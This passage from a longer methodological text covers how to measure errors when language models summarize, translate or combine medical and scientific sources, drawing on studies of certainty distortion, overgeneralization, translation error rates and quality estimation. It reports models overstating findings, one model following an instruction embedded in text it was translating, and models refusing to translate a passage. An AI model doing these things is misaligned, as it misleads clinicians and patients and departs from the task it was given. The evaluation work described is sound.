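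Not every error of this kind is dangerous. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* examined GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 summaries of 100 emergency visits. It reported hallucinations and omissions of relevant information, but rated the potential for harm from individual errors as low on average. Raters of the heart attack calls also often praised the model for leaving out unimportant parts of the conversation. Summarizing consists largely of leaving things out, so someone has to decide beforehand which omissions count as errors.

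### Changes in certainty

In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured *certainty distortion*, the share of rewrites that express more or less certainty than the original. For example, a rewrite might change "may reduce" to "reduces".

The study used 397 sentences about scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. Half of the radiology sentences were chosen because they contained an expression such as "suggests" or "compatible with". Five models paraphrased each sentence. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as if for the New York Times and the radiology sentences in plain language for a patient. The prompts were deliberately simple, like those an ordinary user might write.

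The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, received the original and the rewrite as "Text A" and "Text B", identified the words that express certainty in each, and chose a point on a five-point scale from "clearly A" to "clearly B". Belem and colleagues ran each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and counted the pair as a tie if the judge chose the original once and the rewrite once.

This table gives the percentage of rewrites whose certainty changed:

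| Model | Science, paraphrased | Science, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, for patients | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 | 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 | 37.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 | 43.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 | 49.4 |

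News-style rewriting changed certainty most often. Claude Haiku and Gemini Flash-Lite tended to open with phrases such as "Scientists have" and use stronger verbs such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the original "We find". But paraphrasing alone changed the certainty of at least 37.5% of the scientific sentences, even though it doesn't require shortening the text or making it more appealing to readers.

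Most of the models raised certainty about 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano raised it three times as often as it lowered it on radiology but was roughly balanced on science. Llama was also balanced on science, but on radiology it lowered certainty more often than it raised it. Tentative sentences were affected most. All of the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised the certainty of 50–75% of the least certain scientific sentences, and statement 17 is of that type.

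The reliability of these figures depends on the judge. Belem and colleagues asked 129 people to compare 240 of the pairs, and the people agreed with each other only weakly. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was about 0.25. The judge's ratings correlated better with the consensus than the average person's did (0.47 against 0.34), so it is a reasonable substitute for a person, but people are an unreliable standard here. A noisy judge will register some changes that didn't happen, which inflates the totals in the table. Random noise should inflate increases and decreases about equally, though, so it is unlikely to explain why most models increase certainty more often than they decrease it. The measure also counts slight changes along with clear ones, so a distortion rate of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of the claims have become false.

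Most of the five models were small, but Belem and colleagues also ran two of the tasks on larger models. Size helped less than one might expect. On news rewriting, Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of sentences, compared with 74.8% for Claude Haiku, while GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than its nano version. GPT-5.4 lowered certainty about twice as often as it raised it on this task, whereas Opus 4.7 raised it more often than it lowered it. On radiology paraphrases, the larger models still changed the certainty of between 11% and 27% of sentences.

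The models changed certainty less often when working on whole documents. In 500 scientific abstracts, they changed the certainty of 15–25% of the claims that the judge could match to the original, and in 800 radiology reports they changed only 2–5%. These rates may be closer to those in a pipeline like the hospital's, because its rewriter works on a whole list. The lean toward certainty was stronger in the abstracts, where increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. But Belem and colleagues validated the sentence test against human judgments and have not done the same for the matching procedure, and they describe the results as initial evidence.

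Each model also paraphrased its own output, up to five times. Most of the change to scientific sentences happened in the first paraphrase, while radiology sentences kept shifting toward greater certainty. Claude Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the radiology sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five, while the share with lowered certainty barely moved for any model. The radiology sentences contained about three times as many hedges and similar expressions per 100 words as the scientific ones, so they had more to lose at each step, though the experiment doesn't show that this was the cause.

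Instructions helped only partly. Telling the models to preserve meaning and certainty and to avoid unsupported content reduced the average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. Only the explicit instruction about certainty removed the tendency to overstate. About 40% of the rewrites still differed from their source, but roughly as many were too weak as too strong, so a team that looked only at the average level of certainty would think the instruction had solved the problem.

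### Widened scope

A rewriter can keep hedges such as "may" and still overstate a result by applying it to more people or situations than the researchers did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. In one abstract, weekly doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by Llama 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It omitted the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

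Peters and Chin-Yee count a conclusion as generalized if it has at least one of three features:

- It applies to a whole category without a number or a word like "many", as in "parental warmth is protective".
- It is in the present tense, where a report about one sample would use the past.
- It recommends an action.

They then subtract the number of originals with generalized conclusions from the number of summaries with them. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalized conclusions. The table gives the excess in the summaries, in percentage points, for the four newer models that they tested with three different prompts:

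| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

The right-hand column is surprising. Across the models Peters and Chin-Yee analyzed, telling the model not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion, although it seems to have helped Claude. They suggest that mentioning inaccuracy might make it more likely, much as people told not to think of an elephant tend to do so, but they did not test this. A team would be unwise to add such an instruction without measuring its effect on the model it uses.

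These percentages need careful reading because the criteria are broad. If a study found that bariatric surgery "was associated with" less cancer, a summary saying it "is associated with" less cancer counts as an overgeneralization. Peters and Chin-Yee count this change because the past tense ties a result to the people in the study, but many readers would not notice the difference. The criteria can also miss serious errors. Statement 17 is already in the present tense, so it counts as generalized before any rewriting, and the criteria would not detect the deletion of "may". Belem and colleagues' measure would detect that deletion, but it isn't designed to detect a change from "adults over 65" to "older patients". A team that cares about both errors has to label them separately.

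Readers also disagree about what broad wording covers. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified claims differently, so a nurse may take "older patients" to include people whom the model's source excluded.

The two studies disagree about a common remedy, setting the model's temperature to zero to make its wording less random. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend it because the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at zero than at 0.7. Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion at zero in every model, mostly toward overstatement. The studies used different models and measured different errors, so both findings may be right, but neither justifies a general rule.

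Waiting for better models doesn't seem safe either. In Peters and Chin-Yee's study, newer models tended to generalize more than older ones, though the Claude models stayed close to their sources throughout. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked models whether researchers had already studied 40 questions drawn from newly accepted papers. When asked for a judgment, GPT-6 Astra correctly classed 98% of the questions as unstudied, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this clear. The models also overstated what related papers had established. Across 22 models given the same papers, the more capable ones judged more accurately but had a larger gap between their judgments and their answers. This is not a replication, because answering a research question is a different task from summarizing one document, but it shows that a model can have the correct information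 and still write a misleading text. Zyskind also found that models recognized most of the overstatements when asked to check them separately against the full papers.

### How human writers compare

People make these errors too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies of press releases, news and social media in which about 30% of scientific findings were stated more strongly by the time they reached the public. Their own judge detected a change of certainty in 23.9% of news sentences written by people, compared with 44–75% of the models' news versions of the same findings. The comparison is loose because the journalists may have had information beyond the one sentence, but it suggests that the models were not just imitating the average journalist.

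Specialists do better still, at least on scope. Peters and Chin-Yee compared models' summaries with those in NEJM Journal Watch, where medical experts summarize new articles for other doctors. The experts' summaries of 100 articles were not significantly more likely than the articles to have generalized conclusions. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Peters and Chin-Yee caution that a press officer, who has reasons to make a result sound exciting, might do much worse than the experts.

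The gap between models and people may be small or absent for plain factual errors. In the study with the invented reason for a change of medication, clinicians reviewing summaries of simulated primary care records found 11 inaccuracies in the model's summaries and 12 in those written by clinicians. The reviewers preferred the model's summary in 25 of 70 cases. There were too few errors to show which is more accurate, but the study doesn't support leaving a person's summary unchecked.

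### Estimating *q* on one's own material

Published rates range from under 1% of claims to well over a third of sentences, depending on the model, the task and the definition, so a team has to measure its own rewriter on its own material. The hospital could do so as follows.

1. Fix the model version, the prompt and the settings, and produce briefings from real, signed lists.
2. Split each briefing into claims and draw a random sample from it.
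3. Have two people independently compare each sampled claim with the signed list. They label it as supported, as damaged in one of the six ways, or as something else, and note separately whether each unsupported claim is false.
4. Settle the disagreements, then divide the number of false claims by the number checked. That is the estimate of *q*. The same division for all unsupported claims gives the share that nobody has certified.
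5. Go back through the signed list and mark each important statement that the briefing left out.

The sample should be random because errors may not be spread evenly. The study of emergency visits found that different types of error may appear in different parts of a summary, so checking only the opening paragraph could miss one type almost entirely.

*Trial Files* (2025), a service that summarizes clinical trials for doctors, is a good small example of fixed labels. An annotator compared 30 random summaries with the published abstracts on seven points, including sample size, patients, comparison group and main outcome. Labels this specific are quick to apply, but they would not catch a lost hedge unless one of them covered certainty.

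Two people should label the sentences because their judgments can differ widely. *CARE* (2026) had two clinicians label hallucinated sentences in medical summaries. In one set of 228 sentences, one clinician marked 12 and the other marked 6, and only 4 sentences were on both lists. An estimate based on the first clinician's labels alone would have been double one based on the second's. In other sets the clinicians agreed much better, so a team should calculate its own agreement before it trusts the labels. If the labellers still disagree after discussing a claim, reporting a range is more honest.

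Suppose the hospital checks 400 claims and finds 8 false ones. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.0% to 3.9%. Narrowing the interval to about one percentage point on either side would require checking roughly 750 claims. As a rule of thumb, if a check of *n* claims finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes 300 claims with no errors, and reaching the previous section's target of 0.13% takes about 2,300.

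These calculations treat the claims as independent, which they rarely are. If one briefing goes wrong in several places, its 40 claims provide less information than 40 claims from different briefings. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of claims checked per briefing and *ρ* measures how similar the claims within a briefing are. With a modest *ρ* of 0.05, checking all 40 claims in each of 10 briefings is equivalent to checking only about 136 independent claims, and the interval widens to 0.6–6.0%. Checking 10 claims in each of 40 briefings takes the same number of comparisons but is equivalent to about 276 independent claims, for an interval of 0.9–4.4%. Checking a few claims in many briefings is therefore better.

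A single average can also hide the worst errors. If 10 of the 40 statements are hedged, and the rewriter damages 30% of those but only 1% of the rest, the average is about 8%, which is far from the rate for either group. Since Belem and colleagues found that tentative sentences were the most vulnerable, the hospital should sample extra hedged statements and report their error rate separately.

The labellers will also miss some errors. If they catch 80% of the errors planted to test them, the 8 errors they found suggest that there were about 10, and the estimate of *q* rises from 2% to 2.5%. This estimate applies only to the model, prompt and kind of document that the hospital tested. Changing a scientific paraphrase into a news story raised Claude Haiku's certainty distortion from 48% to 75%, so even a request for a livelier briefing is a reason to measure again.

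## Measuring what translation changes

Unlike a summarizer, a translator is supposed to keep everything. If the Spanish briefing for ward staff adds, omits or changes information from the English one, that is an error. Translation is therefore the clearest test of whether a rewriter preserves meaning.

### How annotators mark and score errors

The most detailed method in common use is *Multidimensional Quality Metrics* (MQM). A professional translator compares the translation with its source, marks each stretch of text that contains an error, and assigns the error a category, such as Accuracy/Mistranslation or Fluency/Grammar, and a severity, either minor or major. A formula then turns the marks into a score. In one widely used version, the penalty is 5 points for a major error and 1 point for most minor errors.

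Suppose the English briefing has kept statement 17 intact, as "The drug may reduce falls by 22% in adults over 65", and the Spanish version reads:

> El medicamento reduce los caídas en un 22 % en adultos mayores.

An annotator might mark it as follows:

| Marked text | Problem | Category | Severity | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| reduce | "May" is missing | Accuracy/Mistranslation | Major | −5 |
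| adultos mayores | Means "older adults", so the age limit is gone | Accuracy/Omission | Major | −5 |
| los caídas | Wrong article (should be "las caídas") | Fluency/Grammar | Minor | −1 |

The sentence scores −11. A second annotator who considered the missing "may" a minor error would give it −7, so the score depends heavily on how severe the annotator judges each error to be. A nurse who reads only the Spanish would notice only the wrong article, the least important of the three errors. The nurse would not notice that "adultos mayores de 65 años" ("adults over 65") had been cut short, because what remains is an ordinary Spanish phrase.

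A cheaper method, *Error Span Annotation* (ESA), keeps the marks and severities but drops the categories. The annotator then gives the whole passage a score from 0 to 100. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the main yearly comparison of translation systems, now mostly uses ESA. The resulting data can show how many serious errors remain but not what kind they are. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) note in *In the Blind* that the category is blank for all 561,481 marked errors in the 2026 release.

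### How many errors remain

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports human evaluations of 16 language pairs. Passages translated from English averaged roughly 110 words, and the organizers picked difficult texts where they had enough to choose from. This table shows some of the results for translation from English. Error counts are averaged over all the systems that people evaluated, including weak ones.

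| Into | Minor errors per passage | Major errors per passage | Best system's score | Human translation's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Japanese | 1.0 | 0.2 | 85.8 | 89.2 |
| Ukrainian | 0.8 | 0.3 | 90.3 | 87.3 |
| Chinese | 1.6 | 0.4 | 88.4 | 82.1 |
| Italian | 1.4 | 0.6 | 79.4 | – |
| Russian | 1.8 | 0.9 | 83.4 | 70.5 |
| Estonian | 2.7 | 1.1 | 78.8 | 83.1 |
| Icelandic | 3.2 | 1.7 | 77.6 | 87.5 |
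| Bhojpuri | 1.7 | 2.0 | 94.9 | 92.6 |
| Maasai | 0.2 | 1.2 | 9.8 | 9.6 |

The rows are hard to compare because different people annotated each language, some much more strictly than others. Comparisons within a row are fairer. The best system beat the human translation in several languages, though Kocmi and colleagues point out that WMT's human translations don't get the careful editing that a sworn or published translation would.

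The Maasai row has few marks but a terrible score, probably because one mark often covered a whole passage. The systems frequently wrote Swahili instead of Maasai. Many Maasai people speak Swahili, but it belongs to a different language family. Even the human translation scored below 10, and the annotators agreed poorly, so the row is weak evidence of exactly how bad the translations were.

In the 2026 evaluation, annotators classed 49.1% of all marked errors as major. Translations that people wrote from scratch came first overall. Kanojia and colleagues calculate that these had 0.30 major errors per passage, compared with 0.55 for their own entry, for which software picked the most promising of up to 26 machine translations of each document.

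Error rates varied widely with the type of text. Kanojia and colleagues' entry had 0.57 marked errors per passage in software texts, 1.05 in news and 3.16 in transcripts of speech. A written briefing is presumably closer to news than to speech. But WMT25 did not include Spanish (Italian is its nearest relative in the table), so the hospital cannot use these results to set *q* for its translator.

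### Numbers, negation and terminology

Since ESA leaves out the categories, the evidence on particular kinds of error comes from narrower tests.

*Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on numbers from real business texts in Chinese and English. The models translated about 99% of decimals correctly but only about 80% of large round figures. Chinese counts in units of ten thousand and a hundred million, so the model has to convert "350 billion" instead of copying it. Two models turned a company's assets of $350 billion into $35 billion, and a third made them $3.5 trillion. In another error, "ranked 4th place" became "won bronze medal" in Chinese. These models are now old, so the rates are out of date, but numbers a translator must convert still seem likely to be riskier than numbers it can copy.

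Number formats can also cause errors. The English number 123.456, copied unchanged into a German text, reads as a hundred and twenty-three thousand. Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, tested five small models that run on an ordinary computer and gave one point for the right value and one for the right local format. When it simply translated the sentence into German, the best model earned 92% of the points for numbers, 81% for dates and 73% for times. In Spanish, the right format also depends on the country, since Spain writes decimals with a comma and Mexico with a point. A program that matches the numbers in the Spanish briefing against the pharmacist's list therefore has to be set to the right convention, or it will flag every correct "0,5" as an error.

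Negation, by contrast, seems close to solved. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that the models it tested preserved negation almost perfectly in most languages. Negative sentences in Chinese appeared to be an exception, but a manual inspection of their English translations showed that 89.8% of the apparent failures were correct translations that the automatic filter had failed to recognize, such as "unclear" for "not clear".

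Specialist terms and names remain harder. Kocmi and colleagues summarize one special test that found high error rates for terminology and proper names in English-to-Russian translation, and two others that found substantial difficulties with legal and sports terms in Icelandic. *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task*, from the German university FAU, describes a competition on scientific texts in English and Turkish in which models still fell well behind human experts at following the experts' terminology. The organizers of WMT's 2026 terminology task subtitled their findings "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them", according to the program on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page. If that holds for medicine, a hospital could help its translator considerably by supplying a list of approved Spanish terms.

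### Missing text, invented text and changed obligations

Some of the worst outputs are not translations at all. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) examined passages that annotators had scored between 0 and 10 out of 100. In most of those that contained hallucinations, the model had refused to translate or had explained how to translate the passage instead of just translating it. The *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026), a collection of deliberately difficult examples, also records outputs that stop partway and outputs in which a model followed an instruction in the source text. Anyone who reads Spanish would spot most of these failures immediately, but nobody in the hospital's pipeline reads the Spanish before the briefing reaches the ward. A single missing sentence is harder to notice, because the sentences around it usually still make sense.

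Changes in the strength of an obligation can be just as hard to see. Suppose the briefing says that nurses *should* check a patient's blood pressure before the first dose. Spanish "debería" is close to "should", whereas "debe" is usually closer to "must". A translator that writes "debe" has turned a recommendation into a duty, and the opposite error would make a compulsory check sound optional. WMT's data don't show how often this happens because the marks have no categories. Belem and colleagues found that models tend to overstate certainty when they paraphrase English, which is a reason for suspicion, but their experiments covered neither obligations nor translation. A hospital that cares about this error should count every "must" and "should" in its own sample.

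### Languages with less training text

Translation quality depends heavily on how much text in the language a model has learned from. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found that invented text was common in translations from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages. Medical conversations were especially affected, and in many cases the models invented the output for the entire set. Some of the invented text was unrelated to the source, and some contained misinformation. Some stayed on topic, which makes it more dangerous to a reader who cannot check it.

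A model may also write in a related, better-resourced language instead of the one requested. Kocmi and colleagues found that systems asked for Egyptian Arabic tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, and many scored below 5 out of 100.

For languages between these extremes, the strongest models may have closed much of the gap. In the 2026 evaluation, Kanojia and colleagues' entry scored 81.0 in Armenian and 78.4 in Kazakh, about the same as its 78.9 in Ukrainian. GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro produced most of the Armenian and Kazakh translations. Comparing scores between languages still requires caution, but these results suggest that not every smaller language fares like Dinka.

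### Discharge instructions

Medical studies count the translation errors that could hurt somebody, which is more useful than counting all errors. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, took 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated them into four languages. Other professional translators, who did not know which version they were reading, then scored the results in 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words.

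An error counted as clinically impactful if it could delay care, impair it or harm the patient. One translation omitted an instruction to take rescue medication. Another changed a reminder to check the position of a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach, into a reminder to check a "test tube". A warning about "changes in sensation" after surgery became one about "changes in poetry".

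The table gives the share of sections, and of whole sets of instructions, with at least one clinically impactful error:

| Language | Sections, AI | Sections, professional | Whole instructions, AI | Whole instructions, professional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

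The Spanish row is the one that matters to the hospital with the briefing. In that row, the AI and the professionals each had 10 bad sections, but the AI's were spread over 8 sets of instructions and the professionals' over only 4. A family cares whether its own instructions contain a dangerous error, and by that measure the AI did worse. But with only 34 sets, the difference could easily be chance. The AI had bad sections in 8 of the 34 sets, or 24%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 40%.

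More than half of the professionally translated Chinese instructions had an error that the graders thought could affect care, so a human translator does not guarantee an accurate translation either.

The hospital's informatics leaders preferred Azure AI Translator, a program built only for translation, because they feared that a general language model would hallucinate. Newer evidence on language models is encouraging, at least for Spanish. Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, had Claude Sonnet translate 100 sets of instructions, and Spanish-speaking physicians and medical interpreters judged the translations accurate. These results don't establish how well Claude would translate into Somali.

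In 2019, Elaine Khoong and colleagues also found a gap between languages when they tested Google Translate on 100 sets of emergency discharge instructions. It translated 92% of the sentences accurately into Spanish and 81% into Chinese, and the researchers considered 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese ones potentially harmful. These are percentages of individual sentences, so they are not directly comparable with the Seattle results.

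In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act already requires a person to review a machine-translated medical document if, for example, its accuracy is essential or its language is technical, as Martos and colleagues explain. The requirement leaves open how the person should do the review and which automatic checks are worth adding.

### Quality estimation

*Quality estimation* means scoring a translation automatically, without a human translation for comparison. Older estimators, such as MetricX and CometKiwi, are models trained to predict human ratings. A newer approach is to prompt a general language model to assess the translation. Both are cheap enough to run on every briefing.

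Kanojia and colleagues first used MetricX and CometKiwi to pick the best translation of each of 3,277 documents. A language-identification program then flagged 154 of the chosen translations as being in the wrong language, though nine of these were probably false alarms because the program confuses Indonesian with Malay. Of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. MetricX and CometKiwi had given high scores to fluent text that matched the English in meaning, regardless of its language. Adding a penalty for the wrong language removed all 154.

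Even then, the scores were a poor measure of quality. When WMT's annotators rated the chosen translations, MetricX's scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with their ratings on documents without video or pictures, and CometKiwi's had 0.19, where 0 would mean no relation. This is a harsh test, since picking the highest-scoring version of each document also selects translations that the estimator overrates. Over all the candidates, the estimators agreed closely with each other, mostly because they could tell usable translations from broken ones. An estimator could therefore catch a garbled briefing but would probably miss a dropped "may".

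Finding the exact location of an error is harder still. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) cites results from WMT25, where the best automatic tools scored 9–13% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed errors and false alarms, while human annotators scored 47%.

Language models may be better judges than the older estimators, at least for ranking whole systems. *North Small Translate* (2026), which describes a Cohere translation model, reports that MetricX and similar tools no longer track human opinion well and uses GPT-5.6 Sol instead. Lavie et al. (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, found that large language models were strong at ranking whole systems but weaker on single passages, where older metrics with a human reference did better. A hospital can therefore use rankings to choose a translator,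 but not to determine whether a particular briefing is safe.

Automatic judges may also penalize good translations for not being literal. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a language-model judge that ranked human translations from scratch mid-table, at 13.3 on average. Its developers could not tell whether those translations were rough or the judge scored wording close to the source higher. WMT's annotators ranked the same category first, which favors the second explanation. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) likewise found that automatic metrics tend to score literal translations higher.

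A team that uses an estimator has to choose the score below which a person reviews the text. *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems* (2026) applies a method from medical testing, which plots the share of bad translations caught against the share of good ones flagged at every possible threshold. The hospital could plot this curve using briefings with planted errors.

### Back-translation

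In *back-translation*, a second translator or model turns the Spanish text back into English, and someone compares the result with the original. This method is appealing because a pharmacist who reads no Spanish can make the comparison.

The weakness of this comparison is that it tests two translations at once, and the second can undo an error in the first. If the Spanish says "El medicamento puede reducir las caídas", a reader may take it to mean that the drug *can* reduce falls, which sounds like an established ability. But "puede" also means "may", so the back-translation could read "The drug may reduce falls", exactly like the original, and the pharmacist would see nothing wrong. The problem is even clearer when the translation is in the wrong language. If a text that should have been in Kazakh is written in Russian, a model will still translate it back into good English, and nobody would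 learn of the mistake.

Back-translation can also make a good translation look wrong. "Podría reducir" expresses the uncertainty better than "puede reducir", but it may come back as "could reduce". A cautious pharmacist who sees "could" in place of "may" might ask for a change that makes the Spanish worse.

Back-translation is easier to defend as one signal among several. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) combines it with other signals, such as disagreement between translations, to decide which English translations of Pali texts a person should review. It calibrates the signals against a sample that has already been reviewed more closely.

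### Revision by a second translator

ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, requires a second person to compare the whole translation with the source after the translator has checked it. This reviser must know both languages, and reading only the Spanish for style does not count. The standard excludes machine translation that a person then corrects, which ISO 18587 covers. The hospital can use the same procedure for its machine-made briefing but could not claim to comply with ISO 17100.

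Of the three checks, only this one shows both texts to a person who can read them, but people miss errors too. In the 2026 evaluation, machine translations corrected by a person had fewer errors per passage than human translations from scratch (0.81 against 1.22), but slightly more major errors (0.36 against 0.30). A fluent draft may lead editors to fix small blemishes but accept some serious mistakes. The two sets may not cover the same passages, so the comparison is only suggestive.

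Machine assistance may help the reviser. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* cites an experiment in which people corrected a model's proposed error marks instead of starting from unmarked text. They found errors that would otherwise have gone unmarked and finished up to 12% faster.

### Statement 17 in Spanish

The three checks have different blind spots, as a few versions of statement 17 show. The entries are what one would expect from how each check works, not results of a test:

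| Spanish version | Quality estimation | Back-translation | Second translator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "…en un 32 %" (wrong number) | May miss it, since one wrong digit barely affects the score | Catches it, as "by 32%" | Should catch it by comparing the figures |
| "…en adultos mayores" (age limit lost) | May miss it | Catches it, as "in older adults" | Should catch it |
| "…puede reducir…" (could mean "can reduce") | Probably misses it | Misses it if "may reduce" comes back | Can catch it and write "podría" |
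| "…podría reducir…" (correct) | Probably passes it | May raise a false alarm over "could reduce" | Passes it |
| The whole sentence in Portuguese | May miss it | Misses it, because the English comes back intact | Catches it at once |

Two small programs would cover some of the gaps cheaply. One would compare the numbers and the other would identify the language.

All these checks normally compare the Spanish with the English briefing. If the English briefing has already dropped the "may", "El medicamento reduce las caídas" is a faithful translation of it, and even a perfect reviser would approve the sentence. The reviser therefore needs the pharmacist's signed list as well as the English briefing.

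## Measuring what changes when sources are combined

A summary or translation usually has one source, so a checker can put the two texts side by side. A rewriter that combines statements can also make a false one entirely out of true ones. Suppose the pharmacist's signed list includes these two statements:

> Nine participants stopped taking the drug early.
>
> Nine participants reported dizziness.

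Suppose a pharmacist has checked 40 statements about a drug study. One says that nine participants stopped taking the drug early, and another says that some participants felt dizzy. A rewriter merges the two into "Nine participants stopped taking the drug early because of dizziness". If most of the nine stopped because they had moved away, the new sentence is false, although both original statements are true. A checker that tests one small fact at a time, as FactScore does, may miss the causal claim. The pharmacist could not have ruled out the error beforehand either, since 40 statements form 780 pairs and the rewriter may join any of them.

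### Other ways to go wrong with correct sources

Now suppose the hospital adds a second trial and its own records to the briefing. More errors become possible, even if every source is correct:

| Kind of error | What the sources establish | What the briefing might say |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hidden disagreement | One trial found 22% fewer falls with the drug. The other found no difference. | Research suggests that the drug may reduce falls by 22%. |
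| Mixed populations | The trial that found 22% fewer falls enrolled adults over 65 living at home. The other, in care homes, found dizziness in 5% of residents. | In care homes, the drug may reduce falls by 22% but causes dizziness in 5% of residents. |
| Mixed dates | The drug cost $40 per patient per month in 2023. The hospital has 200 patients on it in 2026. | The drug costs the hospital $8,000 a month. |
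| Wrong total | On a ward of 200 patients, 4% fell. On a ward of 50, 10% fell. | Across the two wards, 7% of patients fell. |

The correct total is 5.2%, because the larger ward counts for more. A program that checks each number against the signed list would flag both the 7% and a correct 5.2%, since neither is on the list.

The hidden disagreement is probably the hardest to notice. A nurse who looks up the first trial will find the 22% and have no reason to suspect a second trial exists. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that AI research agents should show readers such contradictions instead of smoothing them over. They also describe a real case of citations attached to the wrong claims, similar to the error in the merged sentence, which cited the page on dizziness for a result about falls. ChemCrow's agents, built for chemistry, planned correct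 syntheses but attributed the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

Rasheed and colleagues blame part of this on how search tools choose papers. The tools match text by topic, so a search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" can return a paper showing that it doesn't. The writing agent can then cite that paper in support of the claim it refutes.

### Answers assembled from the news

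News organizations check their articles before publication, so AI assistants that answer questions from the news can be used to test what happens when checked material is combined. In 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran such a test with the BBC, described in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 common questions, in 14 languages, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and told the assistants to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers.

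Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems, such as citing a page that didn't contain the claim or citing nothing, were the most common, at 31%. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, and 14% lacked necessary context (an answer could have several problems). Gemini raised the sourcing average considerably, with significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with about 18% for the other three assistants together.

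Several of the examples are errors in combining information. Copilot discussed Elon Musk's resignation as an adviser to President Trump alongside the dispute over whether Musk had given a Nazi salute, misleadingly implying that the dispute had caused the resignation, and attributed this to the German broadcaster ZDF. In an answer about bird flu, Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, but its source was a BBC article from 2006. Perplexity found nothing about the salute on a Georgian broadcaster's website and concluded that, according to the website, Musk had not given one.

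The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often merge articles from different dates into one misleading account. Stories with changing figures were especially difficult. When broadcasters asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, 47% of the answers had a significant problem other than sourcing.

The 45% is not an estimate of *q*, the rewriter's own error rate. It counts answers, each of which contains many claims, and it includes failures to find the right article. The assistants also relied on Wikipedia, Reddit threads and, in one case, an eBay listing, not only on edited journalism. The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they are asking for more control over how AI companies use their work. But many of the examples include both the source and the answer, so readers can judge those for themselves.

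In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of the assistants' answers had a significant problem, down from 51% about six months earlier. The later round covered 237 answers and the earlier one 362, and their methods differed slightly.

The EBU said in October 2025 that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures. Other groups have produced newer evidence, and some of it looks much more favorable to the assistants.

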